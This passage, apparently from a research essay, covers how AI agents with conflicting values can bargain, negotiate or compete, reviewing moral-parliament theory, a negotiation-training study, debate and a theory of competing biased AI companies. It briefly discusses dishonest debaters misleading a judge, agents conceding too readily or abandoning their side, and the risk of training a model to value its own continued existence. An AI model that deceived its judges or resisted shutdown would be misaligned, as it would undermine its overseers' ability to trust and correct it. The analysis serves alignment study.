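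S might reply that it accepted this risk, expecting to win. That is a fair answer when the principals make their own forecasts and can withstand a loss, as two companies sharing a scheduling system might. But the people S represents made no forecast, and they may be hurt because their agent made a bad one. An organisation with more data would also tend to gain influence over those with less, unless the others recognised its advantage and revised their beliefs before the deal.

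The principals could limit the damage by setting a minimum weight for each of them. Each would give up some of the benefit it expects from the bet, so the policy would no longer be efficient by their own estimates. But the deal would be easier to keep. Critch and Russell warn that principals may not uphold an agreement once its implicit bets have been settled. If the assistant switched to "never disclose", S would be worse off than with its fallback and would leave if it could.

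### A parliament of moral theories

The weights could instead depend on how plausible the values themselves are. Philosophers have studied this idea as a way for one person to act under moral uncertainty, when they are unsure which moral theory is correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a proposal that Nick Bostrom first made in 2006. The person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

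In one example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry.

| View | Kira's credence | What it permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of humans and other vertebrates matters | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

Kira would order the pie if she followed the view she finds most likely, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because some delegates object strongly to each of the other dishes but none object strongly to the curry.

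They suggest a voting method in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with a small minority, whose votes could otherwise decide the outcome. Because a lottery could pick a very unpopular option, they add that the delegates should vote as if there will be a lottery, but the option with the most votes should actually win. This works only because the delegates are imaginary and Kira can suppose that they don't know about the switch. Real agents such as C and S would find out, and the majority would stop making concessions.

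The main alternative to a parliament is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A person multiplies each theory's score for an option by their credence in the theory and adds up the results. This is a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, with credences as weights, and it also needs a common scale for the theories' scores. A theory with very high stakes can dominate the sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them.

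Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine a version of the parliament that uses the Nash solution, with each theory's gain raised to the power of the person's credence in it. This version doesn't require a common scale, and it gives the same answer if the person splits a theory into two identical copies and divides the credence between them. Low-credence theories usually have less influence than under expected choiceworthiness, but they can still dominate if the chosen fallback is bad enough for the more credible theory.

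The two approaches lead to different charitable donations. Suppose James is unsure whether money does more good against poverty or for animal welfare, and on each theory every additional dollar is equally valuable. If he maximises expected choiceworthiness, he should give everything to one cause, unless the two tie. Under the Nash solution, he should divide the money in proportion to his credences if the fallback is each theory's worst outcome. Many people find this division more natural.

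But under the Nash solution, dividing a donation between causes is no better than a lottery that gives the whole sum to one cause, with chances that match the donor's credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the lottery. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

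### One bargain or many

Their other main objection is that the outcome of bargaining depends on which choices the delegates consider together. For example, Jenny faces two unrelated decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She divides her credence equally between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

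| | Kill one | Let two die |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give to reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Give to homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The delegates disagree about both decisions. If they bargain over each one separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin each time. Each of the four combinations has a one-quarter chance, so each theory's expected score is 0. If they bargain over both decisions together, and the fallback is the worst efficient outcome for each theory, they agree to let two die and give to reduce extinction risk. Each theory scores 9, because each delegate gives way on the decision that matters less to its theory.

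Maximising expected choiceworthiness selects letting two die and donating to reduce extinction risk, whether Jenny makes the two decisions separately or together, as long as they are independent under both theories. In the first decision, letting two die scores 19 points higher than killing one under common-sense morality and only 1 point lower under the utilitarian theory. In the donation decision, reducing extinction risk scores 19 points higher than helping homeless people under the utilitarian theory and 1 point lower under common-sense morality.

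Newberry and Ord describe the same dilemma for their parliament. If it makes narrow decisions one by one, it may miss a combination that every delegate would prefer. If it considers all the decisions of a lifetime at once, the problem becomes too complex to solve. They recommend using common sense to decide how many decisions to consider together.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, replies that this is a reminder that decisions are complicated, not an objection to bargaining in principle. He imagines a student with 40% credence that reducing existential risk is the priority and 60% that reducing poverty is. Dividing a career between the two would probably mean failing at both. If the delegates bargain over the student's career and donations together, they might agree on a career in one field and larger donations to the other. He adds that planning a life is difficult even for someone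 with no moral doubts.

The reply is only partly convincing. A person with no moral doubts can often divide a plan into parts and still get close to the best result. But in Jenny's case, dividing the problem lowers both theories' scores from 9 to 0. Plant later returned to this difficulty with Kaczmarek and Lloyd in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, where they call it the main challenge for bargaining approaches.

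Another of Plant's ideas seems more useful here. A delegate could give way on one decision in return for a concession later. Someone who mostly thinks eating meat is permissible might order a salad because the delegate for the other view objects so strongly. The delegate who gave way could then ask for more charity work in return. In Jenny's case, the utilitarian delegate could agree to let two die and later claim the donation. The delegates wouldn't need to plan every decision in advance, but they would need to record favours and trust each other to return them. Real agents would also need a way to enforce these promises.

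Kaczmarek and colleagues also propose a different fallback. Each theory's delegate controls a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory, and spends it as it likes if there is no deal. Suppose Jane has equal credence in a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If half of her money pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, the effects cancel out. Both delegates would rather buy malaria nets, so they agree to buy those instead. C and S could use a similar fallback in which each controls half the hospital's cases. That would give each of them 5, and both would gain by moving to the threat rule.

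Ownership protects a minority view better than a weighted sum does, but it can discourage learning. Plant concedes that his approach may not account for the value of moral information. Each delegate is certain of its own theory, so a delegate would oppose further study that it expects to reduce its share, even if the study would bring the person closer to the truth.

### A merged goal or a standing agreement

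A merged goal can decide cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the hospital's rule doesn't cover patients who reveal someone else's plan to hurt a third person, and that disclosing such plans would silence 60 patients for every injury it prevented. If the assistant's merged goal counts 30 silenced patients as equal to one injury, it will keep these plans confidential. If C and S had instead kept their own values and agreed only on the threat rule, they would have to negotiate again.

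A merged goal can also protect an agent from later changes in bargaining power. If a new law improved S's fallback, a system with the merged goal would keep the threat rule, while under a standing agreement S could demand to renegotiate for better terms. But this protection depends on S being unable to leave, because S would withdraw if its fallback became better for it than the threat rule.

The same permanence makes mistakes harder to correct. If S had exaggerated its utilities when the agents set the weights, the system would favour safety too much in every later case. C would no longer have a veto, and if the merged system had replaced C and S, no agent would be left to object on behalf of confidentiality. A standing agreement takes more time, but each agent can refuse to extend a bad deal to new cases. That is a strong reason to keep the agents separate when they can't verify each other's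 values, or at least to let their principals renegotiate the weights.

C and S could also agree on a range of weights instead of a single number. Any exchange rate between 15 and 52.5 supports the threat rule, so they could adopt that range and let the assistant act alone whenever every rate in it leads to the same decision. The assistant could then keep the third-party plans confidential without new talks, because disclosure would silence 60 patients per injury prevented, which is above the whole range. If disclosure would silence only 40, the decision would depend on the rate, and the assistant would refer the case to C and S.

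## Training language models by having them negotiate

In *Learning to Negotiate*, a workshop paper from March 2026, Anantaprayoon and colleagues have two copies of a language model argue from opposed positions. The researchers give both copies the same overall goal and reward agreements that serve it. In the last section, by contrast, C and S had to bargain over their shared objective before one system could pursue it.

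### The goal: Collective Agency

The researchers call this goal Collective Agency. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, define it as the "infinite expansion of agency across spacetime", where agency is roughly the capacity to act meaningfully. It has four aspects:

- Knowledge: perceiving and understanding more.
- Benevolence: increasing other agents' ability to act.
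- Power: being able to carry out one's intentions.
- Vitality: being able to renew oneself, grow and last.

They propose it because they think fixed targets such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness may not be enough for more advanced systems. They treat the four aspects as inseparable, so an answer gets one score for all four.

It is unclear which choice this goal favors in the hospital example, because keeping a confidence protects the patient's ability to act, while disclosing it protects that of the person in danger. The definition doesn't include the exchange rate between the two that C and S had to bargain over, so the scoring model has to supply one implicitly.

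The goal covers growth in the AI system's own abilities as well as other agents'. The scoring instructions offer some protection by describing power without benevolence as tyranny. But a developer who wants a system to accept being switched off may not want to train it to value its own continued existence.

In the 2025 paper, researchers trained gpt-oss-20b by having it score its own answers for Collective Agency. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 100 new prompts, and preferred the trained model's in 87.2% of the cases where its verdict was consistent. This is good evidence that a model can learn to write what another model recognises as Collective Agency, but weaker evidence about whether the goal is a good one.

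### How the training works

*Learning to Negotiate* adds conflict to this method. The training goes through these steps:

1. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas. About 30% concern high-stakes professional choices, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Another 40% concern relationships, and the rest concern everyday matters, such as a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas.
2. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas. One pair sets speed against quality, and another sets the cheapest option against premium resources. The training program draws a pair for each dilemma.
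3. Two copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, take the two personas. One copy is in training, and the other is a frozen copy of the model at that stage. Each has instructions to propose solutions that increase Collective Agency, fit its own persona and take account of the other's, which it must infer from the conversation.
4. The copies negotiate for at most seven rounds, with one message each per round. After every round, GPT-4o-mini judges whether they have settled on one concrete plan. It can say yes while they are still discussing details, but should say no if one of them has given in unwillingly.
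5. If they agree, the copy in training writes a final answer, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5 for Collective Agency. If they don't agree, the score is 0.
6. A training algorithm uses the scores to change the model.

The researchers limited each negotiation to seven rounds because lower limits caused many more failures. Because the limit is on rounds, the agents don't have to track a clock deadline.

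The algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task, so it doesn't need a general standard for a good score. For each dilemma, the copies hold eight negotiations, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. To calculate each negotiation's "advantage", GRPO subtracts the group's average score from the negotiation's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

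Suppose four of the eight negotiations score 5, three score 4, and one fails and scores 0. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. The best four then get an advantage of about +0.6, the three that scored 4 get 0, and the failed one gets about −2.5. GRPO makes the wording of the best four more likely and the wording of the failed one less likely.

The score is for the final answer, but the updates apply to the words of the dialogue, because the researchers wanted to improve the negotiation itself and considered writing the summary easier. Every word in a dialogue gets the same credit, so a useful proposal and an empty compliment both become more likely if they appear in the same successful negotiation.

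About 3% of the negotiations failed, with an average advantage of −1.69. Another 25% or so provided no training signal because all eight negotiations in their group had the same score. Most of the learning therefore came from GPT-4o-mini scoring some agreements higher than others.

### Results on Qwen3-14B

Training took about 110 hours on a single graphics processor. On dilemmas not used in training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The lowest score in each group rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest reached about 5, the maximum, midway through training. The model mainly learned to avoid bad negotiations, since its best ones had little room to improve.

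Another model, GPT-5.2, then compared the final answers of three versions of Qwen3-14B: one untrained, one trained by negotiating, and one trained on Collective Agency alone by the 2025 method. GPT-5.2 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers dropped any pair on which its verdict changed. The table shows how often the first version won. The first figure in each cell is for answers generated by always picking the most likely next word, and the second is for answers generated by picking words partly at random.

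| Comparison | Conflict resolution | Collective Agency, dilemmas | Collective Agency, open-ended questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiation-trained against untrained | 57%, 63% | 59%, 62% | 52%, 63% |
| Negotiation-trained against trained alone | 68%, 73% | 49%, 51% | 38%, 40% |
| Trained alone against untrained | 40%, 42% | 63%, 58% | 69%, 69% |

The most impressive figures, 68% and 73%, come from a comparison with a model that had become worse than the untrained one at resolving conflicts. The improvement over the untrained model is modest. The 57% figure is also uncertain, because its standard deviation over three runs was almost ten points.

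On open-ended questions, such as how to plan a family holiday, the negotiation-trained model did worse on Collective Agency than the model trained alone, which had trained on similar questions. Scores on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and science did not clearly differ from the untrained model's.

The model trained alone reached agreement in about 1.7 rounds on average, compared with 1.6 for the negotiation-trained model and 2.1 for the untrained model. But GPT-5.2 preferred the untrained model's way of resolving the conflicts, so the speed of an agreement is poor evidence of its quality.

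The comparison also can't show that negotiating caused the improvement, because the two trained models learned from different questions, with different judges and different algorithm settings. A better control would be a single model that is given the same dilemmas and both personas and learns to write a solution without dialogue.

### The therapist and the prisoner

One of the test dilemmas resembles the hospital's. A therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which another person is in prison. Reporting the confession would breach confidentiality and end the therapist's career, but silence would keep an innocent person in prison. One agent plays a persona who honours confidentiality, and the other plays one who pursues justice.

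The published dialogue has only four messages. The confidentiality agent first suggests looking into anonymous reporting, because Collective Agency requires them to help the prisoner too. The justice agent proposes that the therapist guide the client towards a voluntary confession, presented as an act of restitution. The confidentiality agent accepts. The justice agent then adds legal advice and a way to report anonymously, and asks to finalise the plan. The final answer includes only the voluntary confession.

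The untrained model recommended an anonymous disclosure through a legal intermediary, and the model trained alone recommended an anonymous report with the therapist's help. GPT-5.2 preferred the negotiated answer to both because an anonymous confession may not be enough to free the prisoner, which is a sensible objection. But it also criticised the untrained model for promising that its process would ensure exoneration, and the negotiated answer makes the same promise.

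None of the answers covers what the therapist should do if the client refuses to confess. This is the hard part of the dilemma, since both agents would welcome a voluntary confession. Under the negotiated plan, the therapist would presumably stay silent, which would fully preserve confidentiality and leave the prisoner in jail. The agents did find a useful option that both could support, and the hospital might also want its assistant to try persuasion first. But the agents didn't choose between disclosure and silence, although the final answer describes the plan as compromising neither value.

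### Agreement with a supplied goal

The confidentiality agent appealed to Collective Agency in its first message because the researchers had instructed it to pursue that goal. Since they supplied the shared objective, the experiment can't show that agents with conflicting values would find one on their own.

The scoring also gives the agents little reason to defend their personas. GPT-4o-mini receives both personas when it scores an answer, but it is instructed to judge only how well the answer expands Collective Agency, not how well it serves each persona. An agent could abandon its persona in its first message and still receive a 5. This makes the training closer to pure coordination, in which the players want the same outcome, than to the dispute between C and S.

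Rewarding each agent for its own gains can produce a very different negotiator. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for its private economic gain. The model learned to persuade and captured more than twice the surplus that larger models did, including GPT-5.4. So practice at negotiating doesn't by itself make a model more cooperative, because the result depends on what the training rewards.

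### Why nine in ten is a high starting point

Training cut the failure rate by about two thirds, but the untrained model already reached agreement nine times in ten, perhaps because the conflicts were easy. Some pairs of personas differed only in style, such as one that preferred a formal memo and one that preferred a friendly conversation. Even the pair that agreed least often, in which one persona wanted a perfectly orderly plan and the other wanted an element of chaos, agreed 82.5% of the time. The researchers say the personas did not create the strongest possible conflicts.

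Language models may also agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated the discussions of 100 human groups about a logic puzzle. Each agent started with one participant's pre-discussion answer. In two analyses that Shao ran after the outcomes were known, the groups of agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. When the agents used extended reasoning on a version of the puzzle without a memorisable answer, they agreed almost unanimously, but mostly on wrong answers. The experiment shows that a high agreement rate can reflect the agents' tendency to agree rather than the merits of what they agree on, although it tested a logic puzzle and not a conflict of values.

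Agents can also stop representing their side. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) found in *Echoing* that agents dropped their assigned role and mirrored their partner in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and task. This happened mainly in conversations of seven or more agent turns, so it may explain little about negotiations that end after two rounds.

Using the same model on both sides is probably a bigger problem. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) argues that copies of one model share training data and habits of reasoning, so they remain "fundamentally the same reasoner" even when given different instructions. Using a different model for each value perspective substantially reduced what the paper calls artificial consensus. Anantaprayoon and colleagues always paired their model with a copy of itself, so it may have learned conventions that another company's agent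 would not follow.

The negotiation's rules also matter. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents representing several stakeholders debated moral dilemmas with a fixed list of possible actions. Only 6% of the debates ended in full consensus after three rounds. Letting the agents invent new actions and a moderator combine them raised this to just 9%. *Learning to Negotiate* used a much easier setting, in which two agents with a common goal could propose anything they liked.

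### Whether the training rewards giving in

Scoring every failure 0 could teach agents to settle too early, and GRPO's arithmetic makes this more likely. Suppose seven of the eight negotiations end in equally good agreements and one fails. Each agreement has an advantage of about +0.4, and the failure has about −2.6. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, these numbers are the same whether the agreements scored 1 or 5, so it reinforces equally poor agreements as strongly as equally excellent ones.

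The instruction to reject unwilling surrender helps only a little. GPT-4o-mini checks for agreement based on the latest exchange, so it can miss a concession from an earlier round. An agent that gives in politely would probably also pass the check.

The training also includes no situation in which walking away is the right choice. If C and S had fallbacks of 5 and 7.2, for example, they should refuse every deal, but this training would score that refusal 0. A model trained only this way might poorly represent people who have a good fallback.

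These effects are possible but have not been observed. The average score rose along with the agreement rate, which counts against the idea that the model simply learned to agree to anything, though the strength of that evidence depends on the judges.

GPT-4o-mini did the scoring during training. To check it, the researchers had GPT-5.2 score 100 negotiations that GPT-4o-mini had also scored. The two models gave the same score in 28% of cases, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.24. GPT-5.2's own scores had a correlation of 0.93 between two runs. The researchers argue that GRPO only needs negotiations to be ranked correctly, and that GPT-5.2's average score rose with GPT-4o-mini's. But it rose only from 3.22 to 3.58 as GPT-4o-mini's score went from 3 to 5, so GPT-4o-mini could easily rank any two negotiations in the wrong order. GRPO also compares negotiations over the same dilemma,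 while this check used a sample from across the evaluation data.

### The case for the method

Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They didn't test which part of the method produced the gains, and they say that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. They used no human evaluators. They also list the synthetic data, having only two agents and giving a whole dialogue a single score as limits. They recommend that people use such systems to support decisions and keep responsibility for the final choice.

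There is still a reasonable case for the approach. It needs no human labels and little hardware, and it doesn't seem to damage the model's other abilities. GPT-5.2 didn't take part in the training, so the model didn't win just by pleasing the judge it trained with. The model trained alone got better at expressing its assigned value but worse at resolving conflicts, which suggests that developers need to train, or at least test, conflict resolution separately.

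Giving the agents a goal in advance is sometimes reasonable. A hospital can legitimately tell its agents to serve patients and the public, then let them argue about how. A model that reliably looks for options both sides would welcome could then save time and find deals that a fixed list of rules leaves out. The method is better suited to working out how to pursue a mission than to deciding what the mission should be.

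### Negotiative alignment

Mushkani and colleagues start from disagreement among people. In their Montreal study, introduced in the first section, they interviewed 28 residents about what makes a good public space. Twelve people rated the 20 street scenes for inclusivity, accessibility, aesthetics and practicality, first alone and then in discussion groups of three to five. Seventeen people ranked seven of the scenes on twelve criteria.

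People could give two streets similar ratings without having to say which mattered more to them. Ranking the streets required them to choose, which exposed sharper conflicts, particularly between accessibility and aesthetics. For example, a cobbled street may look beautiful to one person and be nearly impassable for another in a wheelchair.

In their main worked example, the researchers score the inclusivity of Vivian Avenue by adjusting the groups' weights over two rounds. LGBTQIA2+ participants rated it 3.0, and the other five groups rated it between 1.7 and 2.0.

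| Stage | Weight of the LGBTQIA2+ group | Score for the street |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.167 | 2.067 |
| After one round | 0.333 | 2.224 |
| After two rounds | 0.322 | 2.204 |
| Participants' own rating after discussion | – | 2.6 |

The first round closes about 30% of the gap between the plain average and the rating people reached by talking. The second round moves slightly away from that rating.

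The published weights fit a rule in which a group's new weight is the average of its old weight and its share of the total distance from the current score. This gives more influence to whichever group disagrees most. It worked here because the outlying group's rating and the discussion's result were both above the average. If the outlying group had rated the street 1.0, the rule would have lowered the score, so the example doesn't show that the rule can predict what people would agree on.

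A minority needs some protection against being averaged away, but the rule gives a group more weight the more it disagrees, so every group also has a reason to exaggerate. If one of the groups that gave 1.7 claimed 1.0 instead, the plain average would fall by about 0.12, but the score after one round would fall by about 0.24.

Despite its name, this example involves no bargaining, because a formula changes the weights and no group makes an offer or can refuse the result. As future work, Mushkani and colleagues suggest giving each group a language-model agent and having the agents exchange proposals under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. They also warn that ordinary bargaining rules assume the parties bargain on equal terms, which marginalised groups often can't do.

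Unlike in *Learning to Negotiate*, the people concerned supplied the ratings and also reached a group rating of their own, so the formula can be checked against it. The weights also show persistent disagreement, which *Learning to Negotiate* treats as a failure worth 0.

### More agents and human judges

Other work avoids some of the limits of *Learning to Negotiate*. *One Model, All Roles* (2026), released a month earlier, has one model play every participant in a group conversation. Developers can choose any reward for the end of the conversation, including the group's satisfaction. The conversation can have more than two parties, but they are still copies of the same model.

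In *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) used views and ratings from people. They gave Claude 3 Opus pairs of opposed opinions about whether a public place felt safe or welcoming. In one example, the model proposed that volunteers host evening activities in a park, using the neighbourhood's community ties to deter the drug dealing that worried one of the two people.

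In the best of the four methods the researchers tested, a separate model estimated how closely a draft matched each person's feelings, and Claude revised the draft in response. Fifty people rated a sample of the compromises and found the ones from this method the most acceptable. The researchers then trained two smaller models to tell good compromises from poor ones. They selected the good compromises by how evenly each one matched the two views, but a proposal that suits neither person can also be perfectly even.

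The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies more directly on people's approval. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), members of a small group write down their opinions, and the system drafts several group statements. It predicts how each member would rank them and holds a simulated election. The members then rank and criticise the results, and the system revises them. Its developers trained it on participants' ratings and rankings.

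*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to the alternative. It also cites Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to work out their own positions. The same objection applies to a training method that scores every failure to agree as 0.

In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained a neutral AI facilitator for groups of three people. In one task, the participants divided real money under rules that gave them unequal bargaining power. In another they had to agree on a charity, and in the third they only had to discuss a policy.

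The facilitator learned from 432 conversations and the participants' feedback. The system revised a written playbook of rules and left the underlying language model unchanged. An AI judge compared each new version of the playbook with the last. The researchers had first adjusted the judge's instructions until its agreement with human annotators reached 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a much closer check on the judge than the one in *Learning to Negotiate*.

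The researchers then tested the playbook in 462 live conversations. The facilitator that used it spoke about 25% less often than facilitators that followed expert-written instructions for each task. Participants also felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction, and their groups were about as productive. The two sets of groups took part at different stages of the project, so some of the difference could come from differences between the participants.

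A future experiment could combine human judgement with agents that take sides. Patients and people at risk could rate the deals that C and S reach, and the reward could depend on the less satisfied group's rating. An agent could then no longer earn the full reward by giving up its own side's values.

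## Competition between misaligned agents instead of agreement

Negotiating agents have to accept a common outcome. Some researchers ask instead whether agents with conflicting values can serve a person without agreeing with one another, by competing to influence what that person does.

### Debate

This idea grew out of debate, a two-player setup in which a human judge picks the winner of an argument between two AI systems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets out a version in which the first agent's payoff is the probability p that the judge accepts its claim, and the second agent's payoff is 1 − p.

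*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, but each agent has chosen the strongest objection it could find, so an answer that survives this line would probably survive others. In the paper's first test, agents competed to convince a program that had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels, and the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

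Debate depends heavily on the judge. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another problem, which Barnes and Christiano identified: a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater has no short rebuttal.

Debate has recently shown better results with human judges than with AI ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models as judges. When the models were assigned no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

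### Biases that cancel

*Emergent Alignment via Competition*, by Collina and colleagues, analyses a setting with any number of AI companies. Unlike debaters, who want only to win, these companies care about what the user ends up doing, not whether the user picks their model.

Their main condition is that some weighted average of the companies' utilities comes close to the user's utility. No single company has to be close. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the true state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be company i's. The condition is that, for every a and y,

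| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε.

The weights w₁ to w_k are nonnegative and add up to 1. The constant c corrects for a company that rates everything too high or too low, and ε is the largest error that remains. All utilities lie between 0 and 1.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical models, each of which favours its sponsor's drugs. Suppose drug X works better for disease 1 and drug Y for disease 2. Each company values good treatment as the doctor does but gets an extra payoff of 0.3 (an invented figure) whenever she prescribes its own drug.

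| Disease and drug | Doctor | Company X | Company Y | Average of the companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease 1, drug X | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Disease 1, drug Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Disease 2, drug X | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Disease 2, drug Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Both companies are badly misaligned, because each prefers its own drug for every patient. But the average of their utilities is always 0.15 above the doctor's, so the condition holds with c = −0.15 and ε = 0.

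### Why a company would offer honest advice

In the game, each company first commits to a conversation rule, which specifies how its model will respond at any point in any conversation. This represents deploying a model with fixed weights. The user learns how the models behave, decides how to question them, and acts on their answers. In equilibrium, no company can gain by changing its model while the others keep theirs.

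Suppose the two diseases are equally common and the doctor has only the models to tell them apart. She will use whichever single model is best for her patients. If both models are uninformative, she might as well prescribe drug X to everyone.

| What the doctor prescribes | Doctor | Company X | Company Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug X for everyone | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The right drug for each disease | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

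Company Y can raise its utility from 0.5 to 0.75 by deploying an honest model, since the doctor will switch to it. Company Y would do even better with a model only slightly more honest than its rival's, but company X could then deploy a more honest one, and the two could keep responding to each other until neither can offer the doctor anything better.

Honest advice raises the doctor's utility by 0.1, so it must also raise the companies' average utility by 0.1. Company X loses 0.05, but company Y gains 0.25. The proofs generalise this example by showing that whenever the user could do better, at least one company would gain by offering her the improvement. An outcome that leaves her worse off is therefore not an equilibrium.

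The companies do have to take account of each other. In another example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. A correct verdict is worth 2 to her and a wrong one 1. A prosecutor always prefers conviction and a defence lawyer always prefers acquittal, but their utilities add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones, which is just convincing enough for the judge to acquit. The judge gets about 1.67 on average instead of 2, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening, so hearing from both lawyers doesn't help her unless they compete.

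### Three theorems

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, which differ in how the user behaves.

| What the user does | Further assumption | Utility she is sure of in any equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consults every model and makes the best possible use of the answers | A perfectly aligned model could lead her to the best action, given all that she and the models know | What a perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2ε |
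| Honestly reports her estimates to every model, then usually picks the action that looks best | Her information and the models' information are substitutes | The best possible, minus 2ε, an estimation error and a cost for imperfect choices |
| Tries out the models, then uses only the best one | None | What a perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2ε |

The assumption in the first row holds if a model can pass on everything it knows. It matters because the user combines advice from several models. If she learns the best action, she will take it no matter which company told her, so every company can expect the same result from being honest.

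The second row assumes that the parties' information consists of substitutes, meaning that each party's knowledge is less useful to someone who already has the other's, as with two readings of the same blood test. A test result that means something only alongside the patient's history would violate this assumption. The user chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(λm), where m is the utility she expects from it and λ measures how reliably she picks the best action. If λ = 10 and she expects two drugs to be worth 0.6 and 0.4, she picks the better one 88% of the time.

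That theorem allows for an imperfect user, but its guarantee may require impossibly long conversations. By its formulas, it takes about 60 trillion rounds to guarantee a 90% probability that her estimates for two drugs are within 0.1 of the truth. Like Nayebi's upper bounds on agreement, this is a worst case, and a real conversation might take only a few rounds.

The third row is closest to how a hospital might choose a product, by testing several and signing a contract with one company. Its guarantee requires no assumption about information, but is weaker when conversations are short. If even a perfectly aligned model couldn't explain everything in the time allowed, the user is guaranteed only what that model could have conveyed.

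Even a small ε can also allow a significant loss. When ε is 0.05, the allowed loss of 2ε is 0.1, which equals the doctor's entire gain from honest advice.

### Evidence for the condition

Two experiments tested whether a weighted combination of misaligned models can match a user better than any single model does. In the first, GPT-4.1-mini followed a prompt to score 1,000 ethical scenarios as an everyday person would, and its scores served as the user's utilities. GPT-4.1 then reworded the prompt 100 times, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the scenarios again with each version, which gave 100 imperfect copies of the user. The second experiment did the same with film ratings, except that the user's utilities were the average ratings of real viewers.

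The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the squared error on the rest.

| | Ethical scenarios | Film ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error cut relative to the best single version, any non-negative weights | 52% | 75% |
| Error cut relative to the best single version, weights adding up to 1 | 52% | 71% |
| Versions out of 100 that received any weight, with non-negative weights | 18 | 26 |

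A plain average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single version. So a user can't get this benefit just by asking many models and averaging their answers. The theorems require only that the right weights exist, not that she knows them.

The third test compared the answers of 50 people from each of four opinion surveys with nine language models' answers to the same questions. The best weighted combination of models again matched people better than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the match.

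These errors are averages, but the theorems need a limit on the worst error over every action and state. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) says of a similar test that a small average error is "necessary but not sufficient". A model that gives good advice on 999 scenarios and terrible advice on one could have a small average error and a large ε.

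The researchers also simulated the competition with up to six companies, each choosing among simple one-message policies. They represented the companies with utility tables rather than language models. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user got at least what the theorem guarantees. In some cases she got exactly that, so the 2ε can't be reduced in general. In most cases, adding a second company brought a large improvement.

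### A bias that every model shares

In the drug example, the companies' biases point in opposite directions. Suppose instead that two companies have the utilities

U₁ = u + s + b and U₂ = u + s − b,

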